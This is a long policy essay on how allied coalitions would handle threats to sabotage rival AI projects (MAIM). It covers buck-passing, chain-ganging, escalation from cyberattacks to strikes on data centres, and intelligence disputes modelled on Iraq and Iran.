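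Suppose any one member could stop the project by attacking it. A member would lose D if the project succeeded and C if it attacked and suffered retaliation, and it believes someone else will attack with probability p. It should attack only if its expected loss from not attacking, (1 − p)D, is greater than C. With D at 400 and C at 100 (invented figures), it should attack if p is below 0.75. A member with the same C that puts D at only 120 should attack only if p is below about 0.17.

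The condition changes if the attack needs every member, because a member's contribution then matters only if all the others take part. If the chance of that is q, the member should take part when qD is greater than C. That requires q to be above 0.25 for the member that puts D at 400, and above about 0.83 for the one that puts it at 120. Doubts about partners therefore give a member a reason to stay out, whereas they give it a reason to act when one member is enough.

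States can pass the buck to gain power over their rivals as well as to avoid the losses of fighting. Stalin wanted to enter the Second World War last, with his army intact, after the other powers had exhausted themselves. A coalition member with its own AI programme might similarly hope that two stronger countries would wreck each other's data centres.

### What tips the balance

Combining these arguments gives four situations. All of them assume that the members expect a rival's AI to be decisive soon.

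| | One member can stop the rival | Stopping the rival takes several members |
|---|---|---|
| **Key partners are hard to replace in time** | Members leave the attack to others, but must rescue an indispensable member that attacks | Strongest pressure to follow a partner into war |
| **Partners are easy to replace** | Strongest temptation to leave the job to others | Members bargain over the cost, and may never act |

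This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has tested it on an AI coalition. The top-left situation may be the most awkward for reluctant members. A hawkish country with important chip factories could attack without their help and still count on their protection, since they couldn't risk letting the rival destroy or capture the factories.

Faster AI progress would push a coalition towards the top row, because members would have less time to replace anybody. It would also make waiting more dangerous. If members can watch a rival's project closely, they may put off a decision, as Britain did in 1938. Alexander Cadogan, a senior British official, accepted that Germany might turn on Britain eventually, but thought that "many things may happen before that." But if members could see that the project was about to succeed, they would all lose their reasons to wait at about the same time. Without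 good evidence, members who already feared the project would want to act early, while the others might never be persuaded. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that uncertainty about whether ASI is possible may be resolved only when it is too late, and that tensions could escalate in the meantime even if ASI is not close.

A partner's confidence in its own defences also affects whether it will support an ally. At Munich in 1938, Neville Chamberlain gave way to Hitler partly because he overestimated what German bombers could do to British cities. By mid-1939 he believed that British fighters could defeat them, and Christensen and Snyder think this made it easier for him to guarantee Poland. They suggested that missile defences might have the same effect on later governments. A host state that trusted its own missile defences might be more willing to support a strike,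 although belief in an ally's defences would make it more willing to stay out.

### The Vassal's Wager

Amadori and colleagues think the Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power backs one superpower in the AI race, is a poor bet. The idea of AI vassals dates back to at least 2018. That year, according to CNAS's *Vassals vs. Rivals* (2023), the technologist Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries would have no choice but to become vassal states of the United States or China.

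One argument against the wager is that several things must all go right. Amadori and colleagues don't estimate the probability of each step, but suppose the patron had a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, an 80% chance of keeping control of it, an 80% chance of avoiding a ruinous war and a 70% chance of then sparing its ally, each given that the earlier steps had gone well. The wager would then succeed about 22% of the time. The middle power would have little influence over the first three steps, and no recourse if the patron betrayed it at the fourth.

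Betting its security on one superpower's victory would also bind the middle power to that patron, because it could hardly stay neutral if the other superpower attacked. The patron would not be bound in return unless the middle power had something the patron could not replace.

However, long odds make the wager a bad one only if there is a better option, and a neutral country would also need somebody to keep control of superintelligence and avoid a war. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a middle power could achieve much alone. Its leverage over chips would not last, and even a nuclear-armed middle power would find it hard to say exactly which AI research it would punish, or to punish it in graduated steps. They therefore propose a coalition. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a partnership of middle powers could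 build its own frontier models.

An essay from the research group Forethought argues that middle powers are unlikely to catch up and recommends that they help the United States in return for concessions. They should demand access to the best American models while the United States still needs their chips, and be willing to sell chips to China if the United States refuses. Later, they could ask for the means to destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off. They could also ask that American superintelligence refuse to attack them. The essay concedes that this safeguard would mean permanently handing power to AI, which Americans might well regard as insane.

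Such a deal is easier to get before anyone has won. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could both gain by promising in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, since a guaranteed 20% of future power is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have no incentive to share. The same should apply to a patron and its ally, so a middle power that waits to see who is winning may find that it has nothing left to bargain with. The United Arab Emirates bargained early, using its money and energy to get American AI, and Chatham House considers it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That is encouraging, but the United States still has rivals and still wants the money, so it still has a reason to share.

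### If the advantage is not decisive

All of this is less urgent if advanced AI spreads quickly between countries or turns into military power slowly. Katzke and Futerman compare a slow transition to the Industrial Revolution, in which a leading country would not necessarily have gained a decisive advantage because others could adopt the technology too. Rendall and colleagues report similar doubts, including some analysts' view that espionage would soon erase any lead. The political scientist James Fearon points out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, and argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from attacks devised by a superintelligence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, many middle powers hope that using AI throughout their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it, though the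 Council doubts that they can become independent of the two leaders if frontier models remain so expensive.

If the sceptics are right, neither chain-ganging nor buck-passing is inevitable. Losing a partner would weaken a government without threatening its survival, so it could refuse to join that partner's war. Members would also have time to divide the burden of restraining a rival, and to make up the shortfall if one of them failed to contribute. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause between the two leading states is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, which would leave a coalition with less to enforce.

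Nuclear weapons are central to the disagreement. Christensen and Snyder thought a world of several nuclear powers might resemble the 1880s, when each of Germany's opponents looked too strong to conquer and Germany attacked none of them. They made an exception for countries with small, vulnerable arsenals, which might still need allies. If superintelligence made every arsenal vulnerable, that exception would apply to every nuclear power.

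Governments could act on a belief in a decisive AI advantage even if it were wrong. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is less likely for now because many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction and because both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Allies that had planned for slow progress would then have very little time to decide which partners they could do without.

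## Whether threats to disable AI projects would draw allies into war

Most of the published debate about MAIM concerns two countries, one racing for superintelligence and the other threatening to sabotage that effort, and hardly mentions allies. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the model, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but if they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does.

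An ally of either country would also want to know who would suffer if the threat failed and somebody carried it out. That depends partly on how likely the threat is to fail.

### Unclear red lines

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so they doubt that China would know when to act if the United States were slowly approaching superintelligence.

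Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a red line, an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

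David Abecassis of MIRI objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that it would take months to years by most projections, and that inspections would let rivals agree on earlier red lines that leave more margin.

These answers work fairly well for a state acting alone, which can leave its threshold vague and decide when the time comes. In a coalition, several governments would have to make that decision together, and a threat vague enough to leave the rival uncertain would also leave the partners uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, a state can use an early escalation to show the rival that it has crossed a line. Some partners might also learn only then where the line was, and disagree with where it had been drawn.

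The risk of a mistaken attack also rises with the number of governments that can attack on their own. Suppose a coalition has five such members, and each has a 10% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that the rival has begun a recursion. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one member is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Shared intelligence would lower this figure because the mistakes would overlap, but it could also lead all five governments into the same mistake. Governments could make these mistakes without a coalition too, but in a coalition the rival may hold all five responsible for one member's attack.

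### Attacks that might fail

Even a well-timed attack might not stop the project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere, or spread it across many sites. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raised a different problem. A state that halts its programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well keep going.

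Let V be what the project is worth to the rival, p the chance that an attack stops it, and H any other harm the attack does to the rival. If the rival expects an attack, racing is worth (1 − p)V − H and halting is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if H is greater than (1 − p)V. With V at 100 and p at 0.8 (invented numbers), H would have to exceed 20. Wasted money counts towards H, but a government that expects to dominate the world may not care much about that. To deter such a government, a coalition would have to threaten things other than the project, which would give the rival more reason to hit back at the coalition's members.

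Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would race at all costs if it expected a robust response. But they argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that did. Threats could steer such a state towards less risky methods, force it to spend resources on protecting its data centres, and make its intentions plain.

This reply partly replaces prevention with delay, which is less reassuring for allies. Delaying a rival might take several attacks, each risking retaliation, and the coalition could lose bases and suppliers along the way. But a coalition has one advantage over a lone state, because its members may make the chips and chip-making machines that the rival needs. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Doing this through export controls would require the supplying countries to agree.

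In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one of MAIM's defenders suggested that stealing a rival's model could also count as maiming, since it narrows the rival's lead. Partners would probably accept theft more readily than bombing. But theft would not reduce the danger of losing control, and two countries would then have the dangerous model.

### Retaliation against the attacker

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the threat of retaliation might deter the attacker. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might respond with a nuclear strike to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. They would have even more reason to hesitate before firing missiles at a data centre.

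Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a project before it becomes dangerous. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out.

That answers some of the objections, but not this one, because here the country whose project is attacked is the one that retaliates. The replies answer this critique of MAIM less well than any other. The power grid example even counts against Hendrycks and Khoja, because if a vague nuclear threat has kept rivals from attacking the American grid, it might also keep them from attacking the power supply of an American data centre.

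Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built ASI. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome is the most worrying for an ally, although in some cases the Americans would carry on in better-protected data centres without going to war. The percentages are one researcher's guesses, and they aren't fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to escalate.

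Delaney adds that attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, a dispute involving a partner would have led to the attack on an AI project, instead of the other way round.

Rehman and colleagues also warned that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their reply is reasonable for the superpowers, which would have reasons to sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. It is less convincing for a partner that can choose whether to join a coalition, host its aircraft or supply its chips, because joining could add to whatever danger the partner may already face from the race.

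They also reject Rehman and colleagues' description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They think the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and its rivals are defending themselves. They expect norms to change once security officials grasp the stakes, after which governments would have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad. A coalition would need norms to change in every country whose help it required. Not every expert would be persuaded. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that AGI could leave an enemy defenceless through cyberattacks, partly because it would have no reliable way into computers kept physically separate from other networks.

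### The CNAS study and the reaction to it

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which made strikes on Chinese data centres a subject of public argument. The study, by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

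The study makes nine recommendations. One is to hold a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. A third is to set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, and to put AGI on the agenda.

Stokes considers bombing riskier than cyberattacks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the study as saying that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, quotes its warning that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that American defence and intelligence agencies should start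 working out what they would need to know before taking extreme measures, according to the Taiwanese news report *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (愛傳媒, 2026).

The study called for planning, but some headlines made it sound like a call to attack. In Germany, the headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described a "crazy proposal" that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. One headline on a technology site is weak evidence of German opinion, but an allied government asked to support a strike would have to deal with coverage like this.

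*Superpowers and AGI* also contains two arguments that a reluctant ally could use to justify waiting. The first is that the first country to build AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. The second is that AGI might emerge gradually and without anybody being able to observe it clearly.

Stokes's recommendation to talk to allies would be more useful if the talks covered the scenario exercise. Otherwise the players might assume they can use bases that a host government would not let them use, or overlook what happens to the host afterwards.

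William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres over their possible future use and warned of war between two nuclear powers. A commentator on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site, acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy but argued that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. Kankan News reported a Shanghai AI researcher's reaction and said in its headline that such talk showed the Americans were getting anxious.

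The most detailed response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Hu wanted China to treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by attacking American military bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and targets in the United States itself, at the same time. He suggested fitting intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads to hit the United States, and wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said the purpose was to make Americans afraid even to consider a strike.

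Hu was writing as a retired journalist and said that officials do not discuss such scenarios in public, so what he wrote is not evidence of Chinese war plans. But many of the regional targets would be in countries that host American forces or companies, and those countries might not have agreed to the strike.

### One strike, from warning to retaliation

Suppose the United States decides to destroy a Chinese data centre with conventional missiles. Escalation could stop at several points before allies were drawn into war.

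1. The warning. American agencies conclude that a Chinese laboratory has begun a recursion. A partner's intelligence service may have supplied some of the evidence. It agreed to share information, but nobody asked it about a strike.
2. The decision. Washington wants to keep the plan secret, because China could copy the model to another site. Every government it consults could leak the plan, so it has a reason to consult only those whose help it needs, and to do so late.
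3. The launch. A submarine or a bomber based in the United States needs no partner's permission. Tankers and fighter escorts flying from a partner's base might, depending on the basing agreement. The host can refuse at this point, perhaps with a few hours to think about it.
4. The flight. Aircraft may need to cross another partner's airspace. If that partner has promised only not to impede operations, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow, it may have given its consent years earlier without knowing the target.
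5. The explosion. China has to decide whether the attack is over or is the start of a larger one. Its government may not believe American assurances, and partners that know little about the plan can't offer any of their own.
6. The retaliation. China fires at American bases in the region, and possibly at data centres and chip plants. A chip plant that supplies American AI companies would be an obvious counterpart to the data centre China has lost, even if its owners and government had no part in the attack.
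7. The request for help. The partners under fire ask the United States for missile defences, which it also needs for its own forces. Partners that China has spared must decide whether to join the war. Those that nobody consulted have a good excuse to stay out.

A partner could easily face retaliation for a strike it did not consent to. A host that refused to let the tankers take off would still have an American base on its soil, and Hu's target list makes no exception for hosts that objected. To be spared, the host might have to announce its refusal before the strike, but that would warn China, and the United States might never forgive the host for doing so.

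China could also strike only the partners' territory, hoping to avoid a bigger war with the United States. Washington would then have to choose between fighting on for its partners and letting the exchange end there. China would not have this option against a lone attacker. A partner that hosts many American troops might be safer, since killing them would make it hard for Washington to stop.

The worst outcome would be nuclear war. RAND researchers studying American long-range strikes judge that China now has a secure second-strike capability, meaning enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. They examined how such strikes might lead China to use nuclear weapons first. A partner could do little to influence China's decision once the United States had launched its missiles.

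### Exposure on each rung of the ladder

Partners would face some risk even if the coalition used only measures much less severe than missile strikes. The table follows the MAIM escalation ladder, but its entries are inferences because the proposal contains little about allies.

| Rung | Partners most exposed | Does the attacker need their agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Those that share intelligence or host listening posts | Usually, but only to the spying |
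| Covert sabotage | Those whose companies supplied the equipment that saboteurs altered | Not always |
| Overt cyberattack | Those whose networks carried the attack, or whose own networks are easy targets | Seldom |
| Physical attack | Hosts of bases, data centres and chip plants | Only for bases, airspace and other direct help |
| Wider hostilities | All members, and neighbours that never joined | No |

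Rivals may disagree about how much each step escalates a conflict. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, while Wildeford and Delaney point to an American policy of possible nuclear retaliation for a severe enough one. A partner could approve a cyberattack as the moderate option while the target sees it as the start of a war.

Delaney's list of possible attacks includes more severe attacks than most partners would probably imagine when they joined. It escalates from cyberattacks to sabotage by hired criminals, assassinations of AI researchers, missile strikes, tactical nuclear weapons and finally a nuclear explosion high above the United States. That explosion would wreck electronics over a huge area, and the damage could reach Canada or Mexico even if neither had anything to do with the project.

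### Projects on an ally's soil

The target might also be in a partner's country from the start. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries that want to harm their rivals. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. The attacks showed that an American company's buildings abroad can be targets, although Iran wasn't enforcing a limit on AI.

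If an American company trained its most advanced model in a partner country, China might find it less risky to attack there than in Nevada. Fear of retaliation would be a weaker deterrent in this case, because China might doubt that Washington would risk nuclear war over a data centre abroad. The host would want a firm American promise to defend the site. Washington might hesitate, since the promise could draw it into a war over a building it could replace in a few years.

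The government hosting a data centre might not want the project to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that if a state began a recursion, its allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned, because they too would suffer if that state lost control. A host government with that concern could cut off the data centre's electricity, which would require neither a missile strike nor China's help, but it would not know in advance how strongly its protector would object.

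## How partners come to disagree about what a rival's AI project can do

When a suspected AI project is in a rival's country, coalition members cannot send an official to look at it, as they could with a data centre on their own soil. Most have to rely on what one or two intelligence services tell them, and they may not believe it. Allies have disagreed over such intelligence about Iraq's weapons and Iran's nuclear programme. No coalition has yet had this kind of dispute about an AI project, but outsiders already disagree even about AI companies that publish a good deal about themselves.

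### From raw intelligence to a split

Usually only one or two members have the satellites, the intercepted messages and the agents. The others get a summary with few details about the sources, because details that would help them judge a source's reliability may also reveal its identity.

Members also need different amounts of proof. A member that expects to lose more if the rival succeeds should be willing to risk retaliation on weaker evidence.

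Two governments can read the same report and reach different conclusions. Suppose one initially sees a 40% chance that the rival is close to superintelligence, and the other sees a 5% chance. Both consider the report six times as likely to appear if the rival is close as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first government should raise its estimate to 80% and the second to 24%. If the second suspects that its more hawkish partner would have found something alarming either way, it might treat the report as only twice as likely, and end up at about 10%. The hawkish partner could address this suspicion by sharing its raw evidence, but it might lose the agent who supplied it.

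An intelligence report can be wrong even if nobody deliberately distorted it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report wrongly placed parts of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. An ally that received only the finished report could not have known how the analyst produced it.

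### Iraq's weapons, 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear finding, and Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. Britain had published a dossier in September claiming that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. France and Germany also suspected that Iraq had kept something illegal, but they wanted to give UN inspectors more time.

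In the Iraq case, Germany, a sceptical ally, controlled one of the most important sources. Much of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence was questioning. The Germans passed on his reports but refused the CIA direct access to him. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the alleged laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Three days later, the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told a conference in Munich, "Excuse me, I am not convinced." A senior CIA officer later said that the Germans had warned him that Curveball might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, denied receiving the warning.

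Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council in March that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents describing Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991. It also found that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and had kept his enemies unsure whether he had such weapons, partly to deter Iran. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

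Sceptics of the Iraq war were right to doubt the evidence. They had shared much of the suspicion behind it, but they judged better than the war's supporters how much proof a war required and what more inspections could provide. A government asked to support a strike on an AI project would probably remember Iraq, and might discount American claims even if the new evidence were good.

### Iran's weapons programme, 2007

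In December 2007, American intelligence agencies published the main findings of a new estimate on Iran. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, accepted that Iran had stopped for a time but said Israel believed it had since resumed.

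Part of the disagreement was about definitions. The American analysts used "nuclear weapons program" to mean weapon design and secret work on uranium. A footnote excluded Iran's declared enrichment plant, which worried Israel a great deal because enriching uranium is the hardest part of making a bomb. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that after this estimate he could hardly have explained a military attack on Iran's nuclear facilities.

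Later evidence supported most of the American finding. In 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Partners could similarly disagree about whether an AI laboratory had paused if it stopped training larger models but kept improving its algorithms, because one government might see the work on algorithms as the dangerous part.

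### Iran's intentions and the June 2025 strikes

In March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. When Israel attacked on 13 June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons, and could have one within months or a year. President Trump sided with Netanyahu over his own intelligence chief. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

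Nobody has publicly shown that Iran's leader had given the order to build a bomb. But the two views weren't quite contradictory, because a country can shorten the time it would need to build one without deciding to do so. The United States and Israel mostly agreed about the uranium but disagreed about what Iran meant to do with it and whether it was safe to wait.

After American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June, the argument shifted to how much damage had been done. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency, in a preliminary, low-confidence assessment that soon leaked, estimated a delay of months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Israel's atomic energy commission put the delay at many years, and the Pentagon settled on one to two. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again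 within months.

These estimates partly measured different things. Bombs can destroy centrifuges but leave the uranium in a tunnel. The IAEA could no longer say where Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% was. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and by November inspectors had still not verified the stock. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again in February 2026.

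Damage to an AI project would be even harder to judge. Satellites can photograph a ruined data centre, but a trained model is a file, and its owner may have copied it to another building before the strike. Partners could then disagree about whether the strike had worked and whether they owed the attacker help with a second one.

### What partners would dispute about an AI project

Large data centres and their power supplies are fairly easy to find, so partners might agree roughly on how much computing a rival has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The count will miss some chips, though. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

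Partners could agree on how many chips a rival has and still disagree about what the chips are for. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. If they responded with sabotage, they would start an unnecessary conflict. Arnold is just as worried about the opposite error, in which American spies miss a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first.

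Satellite images don't reveal improvements in algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it surprised senior American officials and many leading developers, because DeepSeek had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. National differences in opinion may make such surprises more likely. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If that scepticism leads Chinese laboratories to pursue other designs, a coalition that watches only for huge language models could miss them. A partner that shares the scepticism might also see no danger in a training run that alarms its allies.

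The automation of AI research may be the most important sign of danger, and it happens on a company's own servers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic can collect these figures from its own records, but a foreign intelligence service would need an insider or a break-in, and might get only some of them.

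Partners would probably argue longest about the rival's intent, as happened over Iran. The same training run could produce a commercial assistant or be the first step towards military dominance, and the company and its government may have different aims. AI Frontiers also predicts that governments will spread false information to make their projects look less advanced. That would be a sensible way to avoid sabotage, but it would also give reluctant partners a reason to believe, as they already want to, that the project is not very advanced.

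Secrecy about unreleased models adds to the disagreement. In December 2026, Anthropic published a chart that included three internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders who had judged Anthropic by its products had been relying on outdated evidence.

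### How far outsiders have been wrong

Alongside the chart, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Willison (2025) had recorded an earlier correction, in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

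Vladimir Nesov, a careful outsider, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Nesov's comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). After the announcement, Nesov immediately cut the hardware estimate roughly in half, from 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute to 25,000. Nesov also pointed out that the largest models could have used more, because the wording was "most" models.

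A mistake of that size would affect a search for a secret project. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 87,000 chips, while training with 10²⁶ takes about 29,000. An agency looking for the larger cluster could miss the smaller one. At roughly $31,000 a chip, the price MIRI's staff used in their draft treaty, the $3 billion in smuggled hardware would buy about 96,000 H100s, more than enough for either run if one organisation had them all.

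backslashN thought the news was really bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴ operations would still cover a run of 10²⁶, provided that inspectors knew about it. The news is harder on a partner that wants to wait because China has only a tenth of the world's chips, since a small share goes further if training needs less.

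Estimates of the gap between leading and trailing models also vary widely. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag for open models, whose weights anyone can download, at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only hacking ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days.

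All of these estimates could be right, because they compare different models on different tests at different times. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every model by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But a government that wanted to strike could cite the three-month estimate, and one that wanted to negotiate could cite the eight-month estimate.

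### What would help, and what it would cost

The hawkish member could share its raw data, as Israel did in 2007 when it gave Washington photographs from inside a building in the Syrian desert. American analysts agreed with high confidence that the building held a nuclear reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Bush declined to bomb it, and Israel bombed it that September. After the photographs were shared, the two governments agreed on what the building was but not on how much proof an attack required.

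Sharing evidence about a rival's AI project can expose an agent or a hacked computer. The evidence may also contain the rival's training method, which every partner that reads it could then use, a risk that sharing photographs of a reactor does not carry. AI Frontiers describes a fine line between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets. A coalition that shared such files among its members could speed up the spread of the technology it was trying to restrain. Showing them only to a few cleared experts in a closed room would reduce this risk, but the other governments would have to trust the experts.

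A joint assessment body could supply those experts. Britain and the United States already do something like this with public models. In July 2026, the UK AISI and the US CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that its hacking skills were significantly below those of the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Both governments could run the tests themselves, so neither had to reveal intelligence sources. Judging a secret project would be much harder. The state with the best sources would have to let foreign analysts question those sources, and accept both a greater risk of leaks and a written dissent if the others weren't persuaded. In return, its case would be more believable to a parliament that remembers the faulty intelligence on Iraq. The coalition's voting rules would determine whether a divided assessment should block an attack.

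Members could also agree beforehand on what should alarm them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomed the data but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because later training had improved them. A rival could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still become more dangerous.

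A compute threshold has similar gaps. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and the company now recommends 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the company's figures puts it at a competitive disadvantage. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their chips. They think the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. All of this requires the company's cooperation, which a coalition can get more easily from its own members than from a rival.

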